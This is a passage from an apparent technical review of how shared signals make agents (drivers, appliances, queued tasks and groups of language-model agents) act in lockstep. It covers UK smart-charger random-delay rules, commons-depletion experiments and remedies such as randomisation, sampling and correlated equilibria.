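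Mitzenmacher also gave each task information of a different, random age. Waiting times were much shorter than with a fixed delay of the same average length. Different queues appeared shortest to tasks that arrived together, and some tasks had almost current information.

### Appliances with the same threshold

Nardelli and Kühnlenz simulated smart refrigerators on a circuit like the one in the central model. The circuit uses direct current, so voltage, instead of grid frequency, indicates whether supply meets demand. Each refrigerator postpones its cooling cycle when the voltage falls below 98% of its normal level.

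When the voltage dropped below this threshold, all the refrigerators postponed their cycles together. The load fell so far that the voltage rose sharply, and the refrigerators reacted again. The next drop was much deeper than the first, and the swings continued after the original disturbance ended. All the refrigerators had the same goal of a stable voltage, so conflicting goals did not cause the swings.

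Nardelli and Kühnlenz describe early German legislation that required all solar installations to shut down when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The rule did little harm while there were few installations. As their number grew, a shutdown could have removed up to 9 gigawatts at once, about the output of ten large thermal power stations, and caused a blackout across Europe.

### Buyers waiting for the same low price

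Late information and fixed thresholds are not the only ways for agents to fall into step. Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, simulated a million buyers who all see the current price of electricity and never communicate. The buyers want power for jobs that can wait, such as washing. Each has a highest acceptable price, which starts at a random level below the long-run average price of 1. At every step:

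1. If the price is at or below a buyer's limit, the buyer uses one unit of power. The limit then falls to a random lower level, because the need has passed.
2. If the price is above the limit, the buyer waits. With a small probability, usually one in a thousand, the limit rises to a random level between its present value and 1, because the need has grown.

While the price stays high, few people buy power and more and more buyers' price limits drift upwards. Buyers with limits above the recent low prices have already bought, so the other limits collect just below those prices. When the price then falls slightly below its recent lows, many buyers use power at once. An average of 979 of the million buyers used power per step, but in some steps the number was more than a hundred times higher.

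The strategy suits each buyer. Buyers paid an average price of 0.65. Prices fell below 0.5 in only 0.14% of steps, but those steps accounted for 16% of all demand. Large peaks in demand also appeared when the price varied much less, and when each price was independent of the one before.

This makes it hard for an operator to adjust a price by trial, because a safe adjustment depends on how sharply users respond. In the model, demand at the same price could differ more than tenfold, depending on how recently the price had been lower. However, the price followed a preset random course, so the simulation does not show what would happen if an operator raised it during a rush. Krause and colleagues also left out use that cannot wait. If flexible use made up 1% of the average load, a hundredfold peak in it would roughly double the total.

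### When knowing another road slows everyone down

Gentler or more varied reactions help when agents overshoot a good outcome, but not when extra information changes the outcome at which they settle. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) studies this second problem. In the original paradox, which Dietrich Braess described in 1968, a new road can lengthen everyone's trip. In the informational version, the road already exists, and a group of drivers become worse off after learning about it.

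One of their examples has a direct road to the city and an alternative route through a junction. Drivers can reach the junction by road A or road B, and continue from there by road C or road D. With traffic in thousands of drivers and the example's costs converted into minutes, the travel times are:

| Road | Minutes when *x* thousand drivers use it |
|---|---|
| A | 5*x* |
| B | 7.5 + 10*x* |
| C | 13.3*x* |
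| D | 20 |
| Direct | 10*x* |

One group of 3,250 drivers knows B, C and the direct road. The other 1,000 drivers know A, D and the direct road. At first, 750 drivers in the larger group take B and C, and the other 2,500 take the direct road. The smaller group takes A and D. Every trip lasts 25 minutes.

A navigation service then shows road A to the larger group. Now 1,500 of these drivers take A and C, which makes A slower. The smaller group moves to the direct road, joining the other 1,750 drivers. Every trip now lasts 27.5 minutes, and no driver can do better by switching. The information was correct and current, but it made trips 10% slower for everyone, including the drivers who received it.

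Acemoglu and colleagues prove which road networks are immune to the paradox whatever the travel times. The network must consist of one or more sections in a row, and every route through a section must include a road that no other route uses. Two parallel roads meet this condition. The example network does not, because both roads on the route along A and C are also on other routes. Few real networks meet the condition, but failing to meet it means only that some combination of travel times and traffic would produce the paradox. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) adds ring-shaped networks to the immune cases. A navigation company therefore needs to check the new equilibrium as well as how quickly drivers reach it.

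### Acting with a set probability

The simplest way to stop agents from all reacting at once is to have each one respond with a probability below one. In Nardelli and Kühnlenz's refrigerator simulation, randomised reactions kept the voltage stable, provided the designer tuned the settings properly.

The right switching probability depends on how uneven the split is. If each driver on the slower road switches with probability 1/6, a 60:40 split evens out, but a 70:30 split requires 2/7 and a 52:48 split only 1/26. If the probability stays at 1/6, a large group ends up alternating between about 55:45 and 45:55. This adds only 20 seconds to the mean trip, so a rough choice of probability is good enough here.

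The right probability also depends on the number of agents. Suppose a grid is short of 20 kilowatts and 1,000 running refrigerators each draw 100 watts. If each switches off with a probability of 20%, about 200 switch off, give or take 13, and the shortage disappears. If the number of refrigerators grows to 10,000 and the probability stays the same, they cut 200 kilowatts, ten times the shortage. The engineer must lower the probability or give the appliances a signal that shows how large the shortage is.

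Selfish drivers have no reason to deviate from an even split, but a refrigerator's owner can ignore the signal like any other warning. The manufacturer therefore has to build the response into the refrigerator, or the operator has to pay for it.

### Waiting a random time

A random wait spreads the agents' reactions over time. Each agent must draw its own random number, because a shared one would only postpone the joint reaction. Every agent will still react eventually unless it checks the signal again after waiting and finds that others have already solved the problem.

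Britain requires a random wait by law. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, which the UK government brought into force for private charge points in June 2022, contain these rules:

- By default, a charger must wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, which it draws afresh on each occasion to the nearest second.
- The wait applies when charging would start, and also when the rate of charging would rise or fall.
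- The charger must be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and it must be possible to change the maximum remotely.
- The owner can cancel the delay each time.
- The delay does not apply if a user has overridden it, if the charger has already had an equivalent random delay, or if it is providing certain services that help to balance the grid.

The regulations also increase the need for a random delay. The UK government defines peak hours as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays, and chargers must come with a default setting that avoids them. Without a random delay, many cars plugged in during the evening could start charging at exactly 10 p.m.

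Suppose 100,000 cars are set to start charging at the same time, each drawing 7 kilowatts. Without a delay, demand jumps by 700 megawatts at once. Delays spread evenly over the default ten minutes limit the rise to 70 megawatts a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. A 30-minute maximum limits it to about 23 megawatts a minute, but raises the average driver's wait from five minutes to 15. Charging usually takes hours, so all 100,000 cars still end up charging together and the delays don't lower the peak. If the local cable cannot carry the full load, the cars need different time slots or lower charging rates.

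There is little evidence of how well the rule works in practice. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024), which covers events up to September 2023, examined how industry and consumers responded to the rules but did not measure their effect on demand. In early 2023, manufacturers reported that over 90% of the models on sale had the required features, apart from the security features, which became compulsory later. Use of the random delay still appeared to be at an early stage. Consumers were more likely to ignore the smart functions than to override them, which should leave a default delay in place.

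Published averages are not enough to tell whether demand jumps when a cheap tariff begins, because a jump lasting a few minutes would barely show in them. Policy Seed's *Great Britain's Day and Night Electricity Demand Gap* uses half-hourly figures for 2025, when demand averaged 21.69 gigawatts between 11:30 p.m. and 5:30 a.m. and 27.65 gigawatts during the rest of the day. On average, about 850,000 more cars could have charged at 7 kilowatts during the night before demand reached the daytime level.

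Frequency measurements from Germany give clearer evidence that market timing can synchronise a grid. Nardelli and Kühnlenz show that the average frequency for each second of the day, measured over more than a year, spikes at every full hour and less sharply at every quarter-hour, when electricity trading periods change. These spikes reflect the wholesale market, so they do not show how households respond to tariffs. Nardelli and Kühnlenz expect household appliances to cause similar trouble only if many of them respond together. If 1% of appliances avoid an expensive hour, they reduce the peak, but if 10% do, they may create a new one just afterwards.

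The UK government has proposed extending the random delay to home batteries and some electric heating appliances. Its draft calls for a total delay of up to ten minutes where there is a risk of "herding". The consultation closed on 5 February 2026, according to the government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* page. BEAMA, a trade association for makers of electrical equipment, accepts the purpose of the delay but wants it kept to a minimum for car charging.

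### Checking locally before acting

An appliance can also check whether the grid can supply it before it responds to a low price. Nardelli and Kühnlenz simulated washing machines that wait for cheap power, as Krause and colleagues' buyers do. When the price fell after an expensive period, many machines started together and the voltage dropped sharply. In a second run with the same prices, each machine checked the voltage before it started, and the drops were much smaller.

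The check is simple, because an appliance can measure the voltage at its own socket. But if all the machines check at the same instant, they all measure a healthy voltage and all start. A designer should therefore combine the check with a random wait, so that some machines start before others check. Machines in homes at the far end of a power line may have to wait more often, because the voltage there is often lower.

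### Sampling a few options

When there are many options, agents can spread out by looking at only a few of them. Mitzenmacher tested tasks that pick two servers at random and join the shorter queue. This worked better over a wide range of information delays than joining the shortest queue overall, choosing one server at random, or sampling three. Choosing one at random did better only when the information was very old.

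Sampling helps because it limits how many tasks can join any one queue. If each task samples two of the 100 queues, each queue is sampled by only 2% of tasks, so even the emptiest queue can receive at most twice the average number of arrivals. With four samples the limit is four times the average, and with all 100 the emptiest queue can receive every arrival.

Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal (2026), in *Balanced allocation*, tested this on 1,000 simulated queues at 95% of capacity. They compared current information with two kinds of poor information. In one, the queue lengths were so old that about 4,750 new jobs had arrived since the measurement. In the other, the information was current but imprecise, and the scheduler treated any two queues within ten jobs of each other as equal. The average number of jobs per queue was:

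| Queues sampled | Current information | Old information | Imprecise information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 18.75 | 18.87 | 19.15 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 5.88 | 7.16 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 6.57 | 6.57 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 7.42 | 6.27 |

Sampling more queues gave shorter queues when the information was current or imprecise, but sampling two was best when it was old, because larger samples sent more jobs to queues that had been empty some time ago. A designer therefore needs to know whether the information is old or imprecise. When the information is current, sampling two queues instead of four makes the average queue about 50% longer. The method doesn't help with the two roads, because a driver who samples both has full information and makes the same choice as the other drivers.

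If a central system keeps the board, it can instead count each task as soon as the task chooses a server, without waiting for the next update. Mitzenmacher found that this worked better than sampling two servers when updates were rare. But every task has to report its choice to the same board, which brings back some of the overhead of central coordination.

### Broadcasting a range

A sender can also change the message so that agents draw different conclusions from it. *r-Extreme Signalling for Congestion Control* (Mareček, Shorten and Yu, 2018) proposes broadcasting each road's lowest and highest travel times over the last *r* rounds, instead of a single figure. Everyone receives the same message, and both numbers are true.

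The method relies on drivers' different attitudes to risk. Each driver multiplies a road's lowest time by a weight ω and its highest time by 1 − ω, adds the two, and takes the road with the smaller sum. Suppose the left road has recently taken between 50 and 75 minutes, and the right road between 58 and 64. A cautious driver with an ω of 0 compares 75 with 64 and goes right. An optimist with an ω of 1 compares 50 with 58 and goes left. If there are equal numbers of drivers with an ω of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, those at 0.75 and 1 go left and the rest go right, a split of 40:60. If drivers had received only a single time for each road, they would all have chosen the same one.

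Ranges of travel times divide the drivers between the two roads only when one road has both a faster fastest time and a slower slowest time than the other. If the left road has taken between 50 and 60 minutes and the right between 62 and 70, everyone still goes left.

Mareček and colleagues first simulated a small network with two alternative routes. When drivers received either the latest travel time or the average of all past times, traffic flipped from one route to the other. When they received ranges over 5, 10 or 20 rounds, the changes became smaller as the number of rounds grew, and the total cost approached that of the best known equilibrium. Mareček and colleagues then used a standard model of Sioux Falls, with 360,600 drivers and 76 road segments. Ranges again gave a lower total cost and less traffic above the roads' capacity.

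The Sioux Falls result depends on the main simulations' assumption that travel time stops rising once a road reaches its capacity. Without this cap, the results were more mixed, and a range over just two rounds seemed to work best. The proof that traffic settles into a stable pattern uses the whole history instead of recent rounds. It also requires that travel times rise slowly enough with traffic and that the mix of drivers in each round is an independent random draw.

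A range can also be out of date. After an accident clears, the long delay it caused stays in the broadcast for another *r* rounds and keeps cautious drivers away from a road that is free again. Mareček and colleagues leave open how people would respond to ranges in practice. Drivers who all weighed the two figures the same way would still choose the same road, and so might language-model agents built on the same model.

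## Testing groups of language-model agents under shared messages

Copies of one language model reason alike, so a message that reaches all of them can shift their choices in the same direction. Experiments published between 2024 and 2026 tested how groups of language-model agents share roads, energy and other limited resources.

### Four broadcasts on two roads

Ezaki and colleagues used the two identical roads from earlier sections, where a trip takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road. In each run, 50 agents chose a road every morning for 60 rounds, after a random first round. Each choice was a separate call to GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's own road choices and travel times from the last five days, the day's broadcast, and a request to consider how other drivers might react to the same information.

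The experiment compared four broadcasts, with ten runs each:

- No report.
- Numbers: yesterday's travel time on each road.
- A tip: the name of the road that was less crowded yesterday.
- A tip plus a warning: the same tip, and a sentence saying that many drivers are expected to see it and switch, so that road may become congested.

| Broadcast | Mean trip | Agents that change roads each day |
|---|---|---|
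| No report | 96 minutes | 99% |
| Numbers | 71 minutes | 66% |
| Tip | 64 minutes | 71% |
| Tip plus warning | 95 minutes | 7% |

Independent coin flips would give 60.8 minutes, so the agents did worse than chance under every broadcast.

Even without a report, the agents came to switch roads together, because all the drivers on a road experience the same delay. In one run, the split went from 21:29 to 29:21. All 29 drivers on the slower road then switched, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, leaving 48 on one road and two on the other. After that, nearly all the drivers changed roads every morning.

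The effect of a broadcast depends on which agents receive it. Numerical reports shortened the language-model agents' trips but lengthened those of simpler learners. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated agents that keep an estimate of each road's travel time and usually choose the road with the lower estimate. Those agents' trips averaged 61 minutes without a report and 91 minutes with one.

### Why the agents stay on the slow road

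With the warning, about 96% of the agents used the same road. At a split of 47:3, a trip on the busy road takes 95.2 minutes, but an agent that switched alone would need only 26.4 minutes, so the split is far from a Nash equilibrium.

Switching would be a mistake only if at least 22 of the other 46 drivers on the busy road also switched that morning. The warning predicts such a rush. Agents that believe it stay on the busy road, so the rush never happens. The other road is still nearly empty the next day, and the agents receive the same message again.

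The agents did not correct their forecast with experience. When Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten runs to round 100, all ten stayed congested, and the mean trip in the last 40 rounds was 96 minutes. In similar groups of 20, the few agents that tried the empty road had a very fast trip but nearly always returned to the crowded road the next day. Even the circuit agents' simple rule of repeating whatever had just worked would have kept them on the empty road.

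Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning helped only a little, cutting the mean trip from 95 to 86 minutes. The agents could see that the other road had taken about 30 minutes and their own about 90, but only 13% chose the faster road. Giving them a complete record of their own past trips did not help at all.

In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding onto one road. This fits the explanation above, though a model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its choice.

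### Steady bias and daily variation

The time lost compared with an even split has the two parts described earlier, a steady bias towards or away from yesterday's less crowded road and day-to-day variation in the agents' response:

| Broadcast | Agents that take yesterday's less crowded road | Lost to steady bias | Lost to variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96% | 34 minutes | 0.1 minutes |
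| Numbers | 69% | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Tip | 54% | 0.4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Tip plus warning | 4% | 34 minutes | 0.2 minutes |

The first and last rows show the same loss, but without a report almost everyone heads for the emptier road, and with the warning almost everyone avoids it. A designer therefore can't tell from the average trip alone whether agents should react less strongly, as in the first case, or more strongly, as in the second.

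### Changing the message or warning only some agents

The agents respond to the current message more than to their past. In five runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with numbers at round 31. At least 96% of the agents then took the road that had been empty, so the jam moved to that road and the mean trip that day was 94 to 100 minutes. Over rounds 36 to 50, the mean trip was 67 to 74 minutes, about the same as in groups that had received numbers from the start. An operator who withdraws a harmful message from everyone at once should therefore expect one more day of heavy congestion.

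Warning only a minority worked better than warning everyone or no one. In groups of 20, the agents that did not receive the warning received numbers instead:

| Agents warned | Mean trip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 65 minutes |
| 10 | 69 minutes |
| 15 | 80 minutes |
| 20 | 95 minutes |

About 70% of agents given numbers take yesterday's less crowded road, compared with 4% of warned agents. If 30% of the group receives the warning, the two errors cancel and half the group takes each road on average. This calculation predicts the best share to warn fairly well but underestimates the travel time. With 12 of 50 agents warned, it gives 60.2 minutes, while the measured figure was 63.5. The best share also depends on how strongly the model reacts to each message, so a designer would have to measure it again for every model.

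### Other models and reasoning settings

Ezaki and colleagues call a run frozen if the split is very uneven, few agents switch, and the same road stays busier for at least ten rounds in a row. All ten original runs with the warning froze. They later tested other models and settings, with five runs for each message:

| Model and setting | Tip | Tip plus warning | Frozen runs with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
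| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 63.9 minutes | 91.5 minutes | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 66.9 minutes | 70.0 minutes | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 minutes | 74.7 minutes | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 minutes | 78.4 minutes | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 minutes | 89.5 minutes | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 minutes | 88.0 minutes | 0 of 5 |
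| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 minutes | 83.3 minutes | 0 of 5 |

The 30-minute effect of the warning is specific to GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. But Claude and Gemini did badly even with the tip alone, because only about a quarter of their agents followed it. The warning cut that share to 13%. The increase in steady bias added 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini, but their responses also varied less from day to day, which offset most of the added time for Claude and half of it for Gemini. The count of frozen runs exaggerates the difference between models, because three of the five Claude runs did not count as frozen only because slightly more than 20% of agents switched each day.

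Reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini less likely to avoid the tipped road but had the opposite effect on the newer GPT-6 Luna. At its default medium reasoning setting, Luna froze in all ten runs, with or without the warning. In one run with the tip but no warning, 88% of its stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. Luna's agents evidently considered this without being warned, so an operator could not solve the problem by deleting the warning.

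Part of the effect may come from the prompt, which told every agent to think about other drivers' reactions. Ezaki and colleagues did not test a prompt without this instruction, nor did they mix different models on the same roads.

### People on the same roads

Groups of people averaged shorter trips than GPT groups with both kinds of message. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants for 12 groups of 20, and each group played 40 rounds. Shorter trips earned each participant a larger bonus. The six groups that received numbers averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that received the tip and warning averaged 61.8. Choosing by coin flip would also give an average of 62.0 minutes, while GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96.

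On average, people took the previous day's less crowded road 51% of the time, but individuals did not choose at random. Some followed the reports most of the time, others usually did the opposite, and these habits persisted from the first half of the game to the second. Under the warning, 11 of 120 people almost never took the previous day's less crowded road, compared with 98 of 100 GPT agents. The comparison is not exact, because the people's instructions did not ask them to anticipate others' reactions.

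Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents in 24 groups of 20. Everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many.

| Agents in the group | People who took the tipped road | People's mean trip | Agents' mean trip | Group's mean trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
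| 15 | 91% | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

People learned to use the road that the agents avoided. With ten agents, this almost balanced the roads. With 15, the people could not balance them. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the trips last 80 and 40 minutes, and the group averages 70. The people came within about a minute of that result and benefited most from it. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but no agent in any group did.

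The people adapted without knowing what share of the players were AI agents. When asked afterwards, they guessed 63%, 67% and 69% on average, when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%.

The evidence that more agents make the roads less balanced is strong but not conclusive. Every group with 15 agents was less balanced than every group with five or ten. However, groups that needed more people filled first, so the number of agents was partly tied to when people arrived. The main statistical test also treats eight sets of groups as independent, although some shared recruitment sessions.

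### The same state in words, numbers or a table

A broadcast's format can matter as well as its content. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle. At each of 100 steps, every agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself, then moved forward, moved back or stayed. The agents had no goal and no instruction to gather.

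The description was either a numerical summary of six values or a histogram listing the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle. The histogram had two versions, with the same shares but different labels. Each combination of model, description and step length had six runs.

With the longer step, GPT-5.4-mini agents gathered at one point in all six runs with the summary and in none with either histogram. Claude agents gathered in every run with a histogram and in none with the summary. With the shorter step, the GPT results were the same. Claude agents again never gathered with the summary, but they gathered in two of the six runs with one histogram and five of the six with the other.

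The summary leaves out some of the detail in the histograms, and this could explain the difference between groups. To test the effect of the format itself, Ezaki and colleagues froze 48 states and showed each to GPT in different forms. They measured how far the probabilities of the three moves shifted, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. Relabelling the histogram shifted the probabilities by 0.29, compared with 0.09 between repeated measurements of the same text. Putting the summary's numbers in a table shifted them by 0.15 on average, and adding irrelevant text shifted them by 0.41.

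This shows that a designer cannot assume that two versions of a message with the same content will have the same effect. It is not evidence that replacing a sentence with a table would cause a traffic jam, because the circle involves no shared resource and the format tests used single responses.

### Restraint with a shared fish stock

Software agents also face "how much" problems, which they can solve by all showing the same restraint. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organisation whose agents share a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service.

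Much of the work on this problem builds on GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* introduced in 2024. In its fishing scenario, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. From a full lake, the agents can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it.

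GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of runs across the fishing scenario and two similar ones. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never preserved it that long. When the four most successful models could not communicate, their overuse of the resource rose by 22%. Adding a greedy newcomer cut GPT-4o's success rate from 53% to 33%.

Most models did better when the prompt included a sentence warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The warning extended survival by four months on average. *Cooperate or Collapse* presents this as moral reasoning of the form "what if everybody does that?" But the warning also gave agents the sustainable limit, which many models could not calculate reliably, so the number alone may have produced much of the improvement.

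These models are now old. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example in which five agents first work out that they have the same role and compete for the same fish. Each then takes 10 tons in the first month without any agent proposing it. Identical reasoning solves this problem because every copy calculates the same fair share, although on the roads it causes jams.

### Restraint with a shared energy reserve

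In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in July 2026. Four copies of a model each managed a household with its own solar power and battery. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night and had 7.25 left over from the day, so the four together needed 11 more from a shared reserve. The models could also reduce their households' use or add energy to the reserve. If the reserve ran out, the households had to rely on the utility grid.

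The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and starts half full. Like a fish stock, it refills by an amount that depends on its level S:

refill = r · S · (1 − S/60)

The refill is largest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the rate r, setting the largest possible refill above, equal to or below the 11 kilowatt-hours the households needed. In the prompt, they told each agent to maintain its own electricity service for as long as the run lasted, and mentioned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. The agents could not communicate and did not know that a run had 24 rounds.

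The main measure is the average shortfall below half capacity, where 0% means that the reserve never ended a round below that level and 100% means that it was always empty. Each figure is an average of ten runs:

| Largest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

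The agents used the reserve sustainably only when doing so required no sacrifice. At the lowest refill rate, they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and more than 90% of their grid use came in the second half of the run.

At the lowest refill rate, ignoring wear on the reserve, each household had to give up only about 0.46 kilowatt-hours a night, less than 5% of its demand, to keep the reserve from running out. By the same formula, four households that always drew their full 11 kilowatt-hours would empty it in round 10. The models took between 14 and 20 rounds on average to empty it, so they slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

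Unlike the agents in the circuit, these four had information about the whole system, since they saw the reserve's level, capacity and expected refill every round. Selfishness does not fully explain the result either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish households would preserve the reserve for their own later use if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would deplete it about as badly as Grok did. This doesn't prove that the models undervalue the future, since poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills would look the same.

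More reasoning helped only one of the three models. At the lowest refill rate, it cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10%. GPT's shortfall rose from 39% to 46%, which could be chance, and Grok's hardly changed.

The study did not test an overuse warning or a price. Both might work better here than on the roads, because the solution is for every household to cut back by the same small amount.

### Asking too often or asking together

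The bar problem can involve either kind of failure. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (February 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit from a supply of one or two. They knew the number of agents, the capacity and the total requests in recent rounds. An agent won a point if it requested a unit and there was no overload, or if it made no request during an overload. Otherwise it lost a point.

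The study attributes the high overload rates reported earlier, such as 72.5% for four larger models sharing two units, to agents that reason alike and so act together. But independent agents that request too often would also produce such rates. Four independent agents that each request a unit 74% of the time overload the supply in about 72% of rounds.

Groups of three larger models with one unit point to the second explanation. Each group received a different personality in its prompt:

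| Personality | Overload rate |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Follows trends | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

Each optimist requested a unit in most rounds, and their choices were almost uncorrelated, so random numbers that only made those choices more independent would have changed little. These agents needed to request units less often.

The random benchmark of 25.9% is also not quite fair for these groups, because it assumes that each agent requests a unit a third of the time. The scoring rewards agents for not requesting a unit during an overload, so independent agents would earn the most total points by requesting one half the time, which overloads the supply in 50% of rounds. With four agents and two units, the benchmark's request rate is also the one that earns the most total points, so that comparison does not have this problem.

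The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with the study's figures for individual agents, if both describe the same runs. According to the study, 19 of the 20 agents in the runs with four larger models belonged to a moderate type, whose members requested a unit during an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. But an overload happens only when at least three of the four agents request one of the two units, so at a 72.5% overload rate, the average agent must have requested a unit during an overload in at least 54% of rounds.

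### A test procedure

A designer who plans to send a shared message to language-model agents can test it as follows:

1. **Run the whole group.** A single agent that avoids a road because others may crowd it looks sensible, and the harm appears only when 50 agents do it. The group should have its planned size and capacity, and each condition needs several runs. Ezaki and colleagues collected 118,000 decisions, but had only ten independent runs per broadcast.
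2. **Include a baseline.** The test needs a condition without any message and the result for independent random choices. Without the second, the 64 minutes under the tip would look like a success.
3. **Use the exact text.** The prompt, the history and the layout should be the ones that the agents will receive in service. The designer should also try a few rewordings, since one paraphrase of the road warning gave 83 minutes instead of 95. Changing the message halfway through a run shows what would happen if the operator had to withdraw it.
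4. **Test several models at their real settings.** Reasoning improved the result for one GPT model and ruined it for another. The test has to be repeated when a provider updates a model, which can happen without a change of name.
5. **Separate total demand from coordination.** If average demand is too high, the agents need restraint. If the average is right but demand swings more than independent choices would, or one option stays overcrowded, the agents need to spread out.
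6. **Report costs by type of participant.** With 15 agents and five people, the average of 71 minutes hides a gap of 37 minutes between them.

One run with 50 agents and 60 rounds takes 2,950 model calls. Testing three wordings on three models, with five runs each, takes about 133,000 calls. Tests with smaller groups can rule out bad wordings first, but only a full-size test shows how the chosen wording performs.

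The last step also applies when all the participants are AI agents. In the 11-player minority game that Chong and colleagues ran, players won or lost one point per round. A single agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.13 points per round on average, while the ten with a smaller model lost 0.25. When six agents used Pro, they lost an average of 0.46 points per round, while the other five lost 0.13. These figures come from two or three runs each, and the lone agent's advantage could be chance, but the six Pro agents did worse than the agents with the smaller model in both of their runs.

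## Giving agents different cues or roles

Changing the wording can move a group of identical agents from one option to another, but it does not split them between the options. Agents can divide a resource reliably only if something distinguishes them, such as a private number, a memory of past rounds or an assigned role.

### Why identical agents cannot share one slot

Cigler (2013), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Resource Allocation Problems*, describes two wireless sensors from the same production line that are placed in one room and share a single radio frequency. If both transmit in the same time slot, both messages fail. If they run the same deterministic program, they transmit together or stay silent together. The factory could program half the sensors to use odd slots and half to use even slots, but a random pair would still have the same slots about half the time.

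Choosing at random helps only partly. If two sensors each transmit with probability p, the chance that exactly one transmits is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. With N sensors, the best probability is 1/N, and the slot then carries a message 40% of the time with seven sensors and about 37% of the time with a very large number. Each sensor draws from the same distribution without knowing what the others drew, so no choice of p prevents all wasted slots.

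### Correlated equilibrium

Cigler turns the two-sensor problem into a game in which each agent either accesses the slot or yields. One agent's payoffs are:

| | The other yields | The other accesses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent yields | 0 | 0 |
| The agent accesses | 1 | −2 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent always accesses and the other always yields, so the slot is always used, but only by one agent. In the third, each agent accesses with probability 1/3. This is fair, but each agent's expected payoff is 0, because accessing gives ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2 = 0 on average and yielding also gives 0.

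Now suppose a device flips a coin before each slot and privately tells one agent to access and the other to yield. An agent told to access knows the other will yield, so it gets 1 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. An agent told to yield would lose 2 by disobeying. Neither can gain by ignoring its message, and each expects 0.5 per slot.

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium in 1974. It is a way of choosing the agents' messages at random so that no agent can gain by departing from its own while the others follow theirs.

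The device has to send different messages to different agents, but a public coin flip would work just as well if the agents already had roles, so that one accessed the slot on heads and the other on tails. Identical agents can acquire such roles by choosing at random until exactly one of them accesses the slot, and then remembering which one it was. If each accesses the slot with probability 1/2, this takes two rounds on average.

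### Learning turns from a meaningless number

Cigler, whose thesis Boi Faltings supervised, extended this approach to many agents and several identical resources, each of which can serve one agent at a time. Before each slot, every agent sees the same random integer between 1 and K. The integer carries no information about the resources, and could come from a clock or the decimals of a share price. Each agent keeps a table with one entry per integer, which names either a resource or "none". It updates the table as follows:

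1. At the start, the agent fills every entry with a resource chosen at random.
2. When an integer comes up, the agent uses the resource in that entry. If the entry is "none", it watches a random resource instead.
3. If the agent gets the resource to itself, it keeps the entry. If it collides with another agent, it changes the entry to "none" with a set probability.
4. If the resource it watched was free, it enters that resource in its table.

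Suppose two agents want one slot and each gives up with probability ½ after a collision. Half the time, exactly one gives up, and the other then owns the slot whenever the current integer comes up again. If both keep trying, they collide again. If both give up, both find the slot free the next time and claim it, so the contest restarts. The agents settle each integer separately, so one may win the slot for integer 1 and the other for integer 2.

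Once the agents have settled every integer, they waste no capacity. But chance may give some agents more integers than others. Cigler measures this with the fairness index that Chiu and Jain use, and finds a value of

CK / (CK + N − C)

for N agents and C resources. For seven cars that share two charging points, this gives:

| Signal values (K) | Fairness index |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
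| 48 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

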